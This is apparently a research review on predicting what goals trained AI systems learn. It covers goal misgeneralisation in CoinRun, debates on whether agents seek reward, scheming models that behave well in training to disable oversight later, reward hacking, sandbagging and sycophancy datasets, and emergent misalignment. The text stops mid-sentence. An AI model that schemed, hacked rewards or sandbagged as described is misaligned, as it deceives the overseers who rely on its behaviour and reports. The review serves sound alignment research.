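Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The team trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

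Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They report consistent behaviour over ten seeds, so chance had little to do with which rule the network learned, unlike in the bracket and grammar tasks.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. That program collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against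 the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels, varying the share from zero to 20 per cent. A share of 2 per cent, about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. The agent had learned to run and jump well in new surroundings from the varied obstacles in the other levels, but those obstacles gave it no information about whether to go for the coin.

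Varying the reward's position a little doesn't always stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze game, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether the developers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

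An agent can also learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a good player picked up every key. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such proxies partly because the proxies signal success more often than the reward does.

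Language models can show the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked dialogues. In each, the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When Gopher was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

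Which of two such objectives a network learns depends on its implicit bias. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an online post from 2022, illustrates this with CoinRun and discusses whether the neural tangent kernel could predict which objective the network learns. But the kernel describes a very wide network's implicit bias in terms of sums of simple mathematical functions, and nobody yet knows how to express "go to the coin" in those terms.

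### When the telling situations are rare

Real training data often contain a few situations in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when these are enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. A level, meaning one configuration of the environment, is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C.

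In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is near zero and β is near one.

Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 in every level, while a policy that pursues the proxy earns the same reward in 99 per cent of training levels and nothing in the other 1 per cent, where the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. The proxy policy averages 0.99. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop at the proxy policy. A policy that pursues the true goal everywhere but loses 2 per cent of the reward by being slightly slow averages 0.98, so training would select the proxy policy over it. If the two goals require different behaviour in 90 per cent of deployment levels, the proxy policy's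 average falls to 0.10, while the slow policy still averages 0.98.

The first theorem generalises this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than the tolerance ε, then some policy whose training reward is within ε of the best is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than β·C of the true reward there. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. The likelihood that training finds it depends on the network's biases, which the theorem does not cover.

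Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead, which is the same shortfall in reward as in the mouse experiments, measured here for each level. In this method, called minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels that maximise regret, and training looks for the policy whose maximum regret is lowest. The adversary would give the proxy policy only distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1. The slow policy has a regret of 0.02 on every level, so it is now far better.

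According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, for any α and β. This is because, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including those it meets in deployment.

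An adversary that minimised reward would be less useful, because it could choose unsolvable mazes, where no policy gets any reward and the agent has nothing to learn. A regret-maximising adversary avoids these mazes because their regret is zero.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels that distinguish the objectives and the reward is correct in those levels. These are unusual cases, where developers are most likely to get the reward wrong. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't observe which level it is in, because there may then be no policy that is optimal in all levels.

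The team tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, cheese usually lay in the top left corner, in the second it usually lay on a dish, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, and also tried none. With ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents learned the proxy in the first and third games unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun will work in a new task.

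The regret-based methods store levels in which the current policy seems to do much worse than it could, and train on those more often. In the first game, all of these methods learned the true goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of the stored levels. When the team gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving each level with a separate algorithm, ACCEL learned the true goal in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

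Regret can't be calculated exactly for most real tasks, and the methods often failed when they used estimates. Each method stopped working when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, because the adversary can hardly store levels it almost never encounters. When there were no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create some.

The worst failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The method assumed that the highest reward the agent had achieved in a level was the best possible. In this game, the levels that distinguish between objectives have few chests, so the agent rarely scored well in them by luck. The method therefore underestimated the regret in those levels, and the adversary rarely chose them.

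### Should forecasters predict objectives at all?

A network may have no single objective, only many tendencies that different contexts trigger. Training would strengthen each tendency wherever it led to reward, without making the tendencies consistent with one another. The question considered so far, whether the network learned "go to the coin" or "go right", would then be badly posed.

The CoinRun agent supports this view, because a single training run gave its two parts different proxies for the reward. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. The estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, so an actor with the same objective should stop there. When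 the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent that collected apples in a small world where monsters chased it, and that could pick up shields for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. The test episodes lasted 200 steps, and trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. In these tests, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples, so neither "collect shields" nor "collect apples and stay safe" describes its behaviour well.

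Describing the CoinRun agent by a goal can be as useful as saying that a chess program plays to win. A forecaster who knows that the agent goes right can predict roughly where it will end up in tens of thousands of levels it has never seen. A list of its tendencies, such as jumping at the edge of a pit, would miss what the jumps have in common. The better an agent is at getting around obstacles, the more a forecaster can learn from its destination and the less from its individual steps.

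A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that did this. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have done better, ending with a reward of 0 or 1.

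When its usual route is blocked, an agent with a goal should find another way to the same place, while an agent with only a bundle of separate tendencies should break down or repeat its old movements. Real agents may do the first in some respects and the second in others, so we have to measure how well goals describe each agent's behaviour rather than settle the question with a general argument.

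A 2026 proposal for a science of model motivations aims for a middle position. It separates a language model's intentions, the local aims it pursues in one episode, from the more lasting structure of drives, values and priorities that produces them. The priorities determine which drive prevails when two conflict. For example, researchers might find that a model's tendency to help gives way to its tendency to avoid harm, and try to predict at what point. One proposed method, inverse constitution learning, would reconstruct a ranked list of the model's actual priorities from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity. The proposal acknowledges that the true structure may be too intricate to describe in ordinary words.

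Inferring a ranked set of drives from a network's behaviour is a research programme that has not yet produced a method with results. In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The problem is worse here because a ranked set of drives has more adjustable parts than a single reward, so more versions of it will fit. The programme's supporters recognise that ordinary behaviour isn't enough evidence, and they want to add evidence from inside the network and from situations designed so that the candidate sets of drives predict different behaviour.

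### Telling two candidate objectives apart

Before comparing objectives, a tester should check that the agent is pursuing one at all. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is if it has a goal with how probable it is if the agent follows a simple mechanical rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. When they tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and a 7 per cent probability for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

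Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. One can test this by checking whether a little extra training or a better prompt is enough to get the agent to do it. For example, when they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of skill.

The tester then needs a situation in which the candidate objectives would lead to different actions, and some of these situations are much more informative than others. Suppose that an agent seeking the coin collects it in 72 per cent of levels, and an agent that only goes right collects it in 56 per cent. Seeing an agent collect the coin in one level would then shift the odds between these hypotheses by a factor of only 1.3. Placing the coin where the agent can reach it only by turning back would distinguish them almost at once.

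A test can also distinguish only between objectives that would lead to different behaviour in it. Moving the coin rules out "go to the coin" but leaves both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall to distinguish those two. The same experiment shows that evidence from inside a network can mislead, because anyone who had inferred the agent's objective from its critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

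Armstrong and colleagues used a program called ACE to find the candidates. It compared the training levels with 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward from the new levels. It produced two candidate rewards that fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42 per cent. ACE is proprietary, the figures come from its developers, and the two candidates in this game were already known.

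Testers can't always set up in advance a situation that shows which objective an agent is pursuing. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, it needed to get better at chopping whether its objective was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. The two objectives required different behaviour only once the agent was skilled enough to clear almost all the trees, and by then it was already clearing them.

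## Predicting motivations from what reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices determine which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives. To predict its objective, a forecaster therefore has to work out both what the developers reward and what the agent will try during training.

### Actions that the agent never tries

A network trained to label photographs is given the correct label for every training photograph, whatever it answers. A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward only for the actions it takes, so no update can directly reinforce an action it never tries.

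Many developers train agents with policy-gradient methods. The policy gives each action a probability π, and after each action the weights w change as follows:

w ← w + η·(return)·∇log π(action)

The last factor points in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest. The return is the sum of the rewards that come after the action, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. The higher the return, the more the update raises the action's probability.

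Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, which always gives a reward of 1, and action B, which always gives a reward of 0.8. It has a single weight w and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Choosing A raises w by η·(1 − p), and choosing B lowers it by 0.8·η·p. Both rewards are positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it has just taken.

Averaged over the two choices, w changes by 0.2·η·p·(1 − p), which is always positive, so an agent that followed this average would end up choosing A regardless of the random seed. A real agent instead updates on the choices it samples. Suppose w starts at 0, so that both choices are equally likely at first, and the step size η is 10, which is deliberately large. If the agent first picks A, w rises to 5 and p, the probability of choosing A, rises to 0.993. If it first picks B, w falls to −4 and p to 0.018,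 and every further B makes A even less likely.

About 53 per cent of the runs that begin with B have still not tried A after another 1,000 steps, and about 23 per cent have not tried it after a million. During those first 1,000 steps, trying A once would reverse the preference.

With a step size of 0.1, this kind of luck hardly matters. Developers can also reduce its effect by subtracting a typical reward before each update. If they subtract 0.9, A counts as +0.1 and B as −0.1. The average update stays the same, but choosing B now makes B less likely. A forecaster who knew only that A earns more reward than B would miss the effects of the step size and the subtraction.

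Theorists have proved that policy-gradient training converges to the highest possible expected reward in some settings. The best-known proofs are for policies that store a separate preference for every action in every situation. They assume that each update uses the exact average gradient and that training can start in any situation. These conditions don't hold for a large network, which shares its weights between situations, learns from samples and is never trained on most of the situations it could be in.

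Even where such a theorem applies, it predicts only how much reward the agent will get, not which of the many objectives that fit its training behaviour the agent has learned.

### Is reward what a trained agent seeks?

A trained agent might pursue reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by policy gradients probably won't have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

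In his argument, reward is only a number that sets the size of each update to the weights. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to this action were probably about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But so far no update has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so the robot has no reason to seize it.

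Turner argues that convergence theorems don't contradict this, because they require the agent to explore everything, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring situations. If pressing the button gave enough reward, its value would eventually spread through the whole table and the agent would go and press it. But a robot that has never pressed the button has never been rewarded for it, just like the runs that never try A.

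Others argue that if training keeps whatever earns high reward, it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. In the earlier maze with red doors, it would also select for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that care mainly about it. This comparison shows that the inference is invalid, though Turner accepts that its conclusion could still be true in a particular case.

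He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods in which the agent has no explicit model of its environment. Critics object that this leaves out systems such as AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches ahead for winning moves. He also allows that very broad training could favour reward-seeking. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets uses different skills for each, but thoughts about reward could help with both, so updates from both tasks would strengthen those thoughts.

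The argument is weakest for language models, which Turner says he had not yet analysed. It relies on the agent not already thinking about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but a pretrained language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about graders, test scores and reinforcement learning. If the model sometimes reasons about what a grader will accept, and this leads to high reward, the update will strengthen that reasoning in the same way as it strengthens the thoughts about rubbish.

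### The behavioral selection model

Turner's argument leaves reward-seeking as one possibility among several, and a forecaster needs some way to compare them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, uses what its author calls the behavioral selection model. The idea is to ask which motives would, by driving an agent's actions in training, cause training to keep them. For an agent that writes software, a simplified version of the causal graph is a chain:

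action → tests pass → reward → return → influence in deployment → long-term power

A motive contributes to an action, such as writing code. When the code passes the tests, a grading program gives it a reward. The reward counts toward the return, which determines how strongly the update reinforces the action and the computations behind it. The reinforced motives then influence the deployed model, with further consequences that could eventually include power for the model.

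A motive can aim at any point on this chain:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes after deployment, such as power to pursue a long-term goal, and behave well in training because this lets them keep their influence until then.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives aimed at earlier points, such as making the visible tests pass or flattering the user.

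All of these can earn close to the maximum reward, if a kludge's drives fit the training tasks well enough. If the tests have a loophole, all of them will reward hack, meaning they will exploit the flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Observing reward hacking therefore does not reveal a model's motive. But a schemer that gets a chance to disable its oversight after deployment has a reason to take it, while a kludge may have no drive that applies to such an unfamiliar situation.

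Fitness-seekers can also differ from one another. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. An agent that wants the most total reward over the episode waits for the 1.5. One that wants the highest return on its current action takes the 1, because discounting reduces the later reward to 0.75. The policy-gradient update reinforces actions according to their discounted return, so here it favours the second agent. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, as is common for language models, the two agents behave identically, so training favours neither.

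*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes models that seek reward only in the current episode from models that seek it for a larger "self", such as all models with the same weights. The broader motive is more like a schemer's because it gives a model reasons to care about what happens after the episode ends.

Redwood Research suggests that developers could detect some reward-seekers with honest tests, in which they truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that cares only about current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. But the model may not believe the offer. If developers train models to pass such tests, they may also get schemers or models that seek influence more patiently. Both would pass, so a forecaster would need to know whether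 training had included similar tests before treating a pass as evidence of good motives.

### What decides between equally rewarded motives

A rough formula shows why reward can't settle the matter. Suppose each update multiplies a motive's influence by exp(η·reward). After n updates, the odds between two motives are

odds after = odds before·exp(η·n·d)

where d is the difference between their average rewards. With a step size of 0.01 and 100,000 updates, a difference of just 0.01 changes the odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the difference is zero, the odds stay exactly as they were. Real motives share weights and change as training continues, so the formula is only an illustration, but it identifies two quantities that a forecaster would need: small differences in reward, and the odds before selection.

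Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for whatever decides between equally rewarded motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge, because updates from every task reinforce it. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs additional reasoning to work out that behaving well in training serves that goal, and to check that this is still true. If the answer in training is always to behave well, the network never uses the rest of this machinery, which may degrade and leave a fitness-seeker.

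Having a single goal may help less than this suggests. A network whose goal is to score well still has to know how to write code, and the thought "I should do well on this test" replaces very little of that knowledge. If a reward-seeker needs almost everything the best kludge needs, its goal saves hardly any complexity. Forecasters have no numbers for any of these considerations to put into the formula.

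The model's author has since acknowledged that it also omits an important cause of motives, which is an AI's own reflection on what it wants. A system that reasons at length about its goals could change them without any update to its weights. Culture shaped many human motives long after natural selection had shaped people, and AI systems that remember past work and communicate with one another could similarly develop new motives after deployment. A forecast based only on training rewards would then be out of date, even if it had been correct at release.

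### The counting argument for scheming

When different motivations would earn equal reward, some researchers estimate how likely each is by counting the possible models that have it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that if behaving well in training is a good way to gain power later, almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do it. A model that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems would both behave well during training. Models that behave well without scheming need much more specific goals, so schemers in some sense outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that earn high reward.

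Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has gone through ordinary training on varied long tasks. He has several reasons to doubt that such a model would scheme. Updates may keep changing a schemer's goal even while it behaves well, so scheming could fail to protect the goal. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may reduce reward. And before a model understands that it is in training, training works against any long-term goal that makes it sacrifice reward.

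Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. Vastly more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, because a function that memorises can give any answers on new inputs, while one that generalises must give the right ones. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new inputs.

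Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so if training picked at random from all the functions that fit the 992 problems, the chance of getting even two particular new problems right would be one in 400 million. Yet real networks do learn to add. Training can also find networks that fail to generalise. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on new images. These classifiers got nearly all the training images right but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Classifiers trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 per cent.

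They conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule of giving outcomes equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. The two figures are not for exactly the same event, but this explains little of the gap.

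Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain a goal that one could replace without changing the rest of the network. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. So knowing a system's internal criterion may not be enough to predict its behavior. This is a good reason for caution about internal goals, but it doesn't rule them out. People often act on a goal they have in mind, such as when they buy a ticket because they want to visit a city, and a capable AI system might do the same.

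### Counting functions or counting networks

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defended a corrected version of the argument. This version counts the network's parameter settings instead of functions, as the volume account of simplicity does.

Suppose a toy network has 30 on/off switches, and a general rule for addition needs 10 of them in particular positions. The other 20 can be in any position, so 2^20 settings, or about a million, produce the rule. A memorised table needs 25 switches to store the training answers, and the remaining five determine its answers on new problems. There are therefore 32 such tables, each produced by one setting. The tables outnumber the general rule by 32 to one as functions, but the rule has 32,768 times as many settings as all the tables combined. The corrected argument, which counts settings, agrees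 with the evidence that networks generalise.

Counting settings favours schemers only if their reasoning about training takes fewer switches than a non-schemer's goal. Suppose that a non-schemer needs 15 switches to specify its goal. A schemer can leave these free, since nearly any goal will do, but needs c additional switches for its reasoning about training. Schemers then have 2^(15−c) times as many settings as non-schemers, which is 32 times as many if c is 10 and only one thirty-second as many if c is 20. Nobody knows either number for a large network. Carlsmith guesses that the additional reasoning takes more switches than the simpler goal saves, partly because any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway, and pointing to a concept that is already there may take few switches.

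Differences in reward can also easily outweigh the number of possible schemers. In the earlier formula, an average loss of 0.01 per update reduced the odds by a factor of 22,000, which cancels an advantage of about 14 switches. If scheming reduces reward even slightly throughout a long training run, the number of possible schemers may not matter.

Defenders of a looser version of the argument say that it was meant only for someone who doesn't know which networks SGD tends to produce. On this view, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested large networks. The finding that networks generalise is evidence against schemers only if whatever makes SGD avoid overfitting also makes it avoid scheming. If SGD avoids overfitting because of a bias towards simplicity, that bias might even favour schemers. A schemer also differs from a network that has memorised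 its data, because a schemer pursues the same goal competently during and after training.

The CoinRun experiments are relevant to this disagreement. Randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, even though countless strange objectives still fitted the data. But the CoinRun agents could not understand that they were in training. An agent that understood this could pursue a strange objective and still collect every coin until training ended, so adding more levels with randomly placed coins would not select against it.

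### Does a large number of goals make them likely?

Inferring that the learned goal is probably bad because most possible goals are bad requires a way to assign probabilities to goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of assigning them with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox involves an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

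If we pick the two end points at random, the answer is one third. If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is one half. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is one quarter. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. We need to know how the chord was chosen to say which answer is right.

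A commenter objected that the choice of method makes little difference for AI goals, because friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any distribution not designed to favour them. The post's author replied that this only counts distributions instead of goals, and compared the case to biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs. Yet many such animals have evolved legs, because legs are useful and selection is strong.

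So the inference isn't valid as it stands. Counting can show that a very wide range of goals is compatible with good behaviour in training, so that behaviour shouldn't be treated as proof of good motives. To get a probability, a forecaster has to add a claim about which networks training is likely to produce, and the gap between the estimates of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent comes almost entirely from disagreement about that claim.

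### The same hack under a different prompt

Researchers can use reward hacking to test whether rewards alone determine what a model becomes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments with language models that could learn to hack during reinforcement learning. Once a model began to hack, its scores on tests of broader misalignment clearly rose, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This comparison alone doesn't prove that hacking caused the misalignment, because the runs with hacking may have differed in other ways.

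The team then changed the training prompts to present hacking as compatible with being an aligned model, a technique called inoculation prompting. Models trained this way scored much like models that had never learned to hack, and were less misaligned than models that learned to hack under ordinary prompts.

A forecaster who knew only that training rewarded hacking would have made the same prediction for both groups of hackers and been wrong about at least one. The behavioral selection model can fit the result if the forecaster also knows the prompts. A model that wants to do what its developers intended will earn less reward than one that hacks if the prompts don't permit hacking, so training selects against its motive. When the prompts do permit it, the model can hack too, and its motive survives. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting as a way to help aligned motives stay competitive.

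The second intervention was to train a model, before reinforcement learning, on artificially written documents meant to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour. The model then expressed this belief significantly more often than the original model, including in debates and under adversarial prompts, and it judged its own hacks more favourably. Unexpectedly, this did not protect it from the broader misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about hacking, even when consistent, are therefore not enough to predict how learning to hack will change it.

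Tests can also overestimate how well an intervention has worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave a model that behaves well in ordinary tests but is still misaligned when a particular cue appears in its context. Low misalignment scores after training are therefore weaker evidence of success if the tests don't include the cues that were present during training.

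### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from what a language model learned before reinforcement learning. To predict the next word in novels, speeches and online arguments, a network has to model the people who wrote or appear in them. On this account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

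A forecaster can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Suppose that, before training, the odds that the Assistant is malicious are one to 1,000, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to cheat on a test without permission. Three independent examples of cheating would bring the odds to one to one. If the prompt asks for the cheat, both characters are about equally likely to comply, so the odds stay at about one to 1,000. This calculation captures how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting, which works by changing the prompt so that the behaviour implies something different about the character. Gradient descent doesn't literally carry out the calculation.

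Both models can explain why the prompt matters, but they differ more clearly about behaviour that training never rewarded. Selection by reward doesn't directly explain why an AI that cheats on coding tests would also become hostile in conversation, unless one motive causes both. The persona model predicts that the two will occur together, because characters in human writing who cheat also tend to be hostile. The rise in broader misalignment among AIs that learned to reward hack fits this prediction.

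Marks and colleagues give a more striking example of a motive that reward is unlikely to have produced. They wrote the beginning of an answer for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which the assistant was careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the answer by naming paperclips as the goal. They consider it extremely implausible that any part of post-training had encouraged an interest in paperclips. The model probably took the goal from stories about dangerous AI, where paperclips are a stock example. This shows where a model gets material for a character, but it doesn't show that the model was secretly pursuing paperclips, since the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal.

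The failed inoculation with documents is harder to explain with the persona model. According to Marks and colleagues, statements about the Assistant can shape the character just as demonstrations can. They cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told to be Pangolin. If so, documents describing hacking as acceptable should have made hacking weaker evidence of a bad character. Perhaps the documents changed what the model said about hacking without changing the character that the hacks brought out, but the persona model did not predict this.

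The two models may also diverge as developers do more reinforcement learning. A LessWrong comment on *The Persona Selection Model* compares it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computation than pretraining and distorts the existing character instead of replacing it with another learned in pretraining. A forecaster could then no longer look for a familiar human type that fits the model's behaviour, and would have to rely more on which motives the rewards had favoured. Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the character explains an assistant's behaviour even today, and whether the network might have goals of its own that the character hides.

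## Forecasting behaviour from the training data before the run

Developers have the training data before a run starts, so an obvious way to forecast a model's behaviour is to read it. In 2025, Jan Betley and others found that this can fail badly. They fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws, and the models became broadly misaligned, sometimes giving harmful or deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw is called emergent misalignment. Someone who had read the data would probably have predicted only more insecure code.

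Betley and others also found that training on outdated bird names can make a model act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preference from data that contain no reference to it, such as lists of numbers. The persona selection model can explain the insecure code result by treating the code as a sign of a bad character. But explaining such a result afterwards is easier than predicting which datasets will produce one.

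### Theory and track records

For the two-weight model, we derived the trained output for (1, 0) from the starting weights and the update rule. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on a thousand conversations. A forecaster can instead predict from the results of earlier runs, as an insurer predicts next year's accidents from last year's without knowing why any particular driver will crash.

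A derivation has explicit assumptions, so we can check whether a new case meets them. A forecast from past runs is reliable only if the next run resembles them in the ways that matter, and the forecaster may not know what those are. In the bracket experiments, for example, the training settings hardly helped with a combination that was new to the forecaster. A fair test of such forecasts therefore needs models and data that the forecaster hasn't seen.

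### Five thousand questions about fine-tuning

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a test of this kind, AlignmentForecastBench. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase that failure. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. It has somewhat more than 5,000 questions, out of 8,704 possible combinations, because the team did not train every model on every dataset.

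Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one kind of flaw in one subject. In the business dataset, the assistant is sycophantic, pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. In the coding dataset, it sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. One language model wrote these answers, and another kept only those that a safety reviewer would probably not flag. Six more datasets contain questions with correct answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy. The remaining 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and most have flawed examples mixed in at 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

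To measure each failure mode, the team used 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. In one question, a user says that putting their entire savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the misaligned answer praises this instinct. Every model answered each question 20 times before and after fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues say that a failure has emerged if the increase passes two checks. The first is a statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the answers to each question before and after training and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain. With 200 questions, this test can detect a rise of only half a percentage point, which may not matter in practice. The second check therefore requires the average increase to exceed

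μ + K·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model. Suppose these datasets raise a model's sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 3. Sycophancy then has to rise by more than 1.7 points to count. The team chose K separately for each model so that harmless data would rarely pass.

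They fitted their forecaster on the 12 less capable models and tested it on the five most capable, using nine datasets that they had also held out. This imitates the situation of a developer who has studied older models and wants to know how a stronger one will respond to new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or 22 per cent.

### Four signals and a logistic model

Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or failure mode. Their forecaster therefore relies mainly on reading the data, and it combines four signals:

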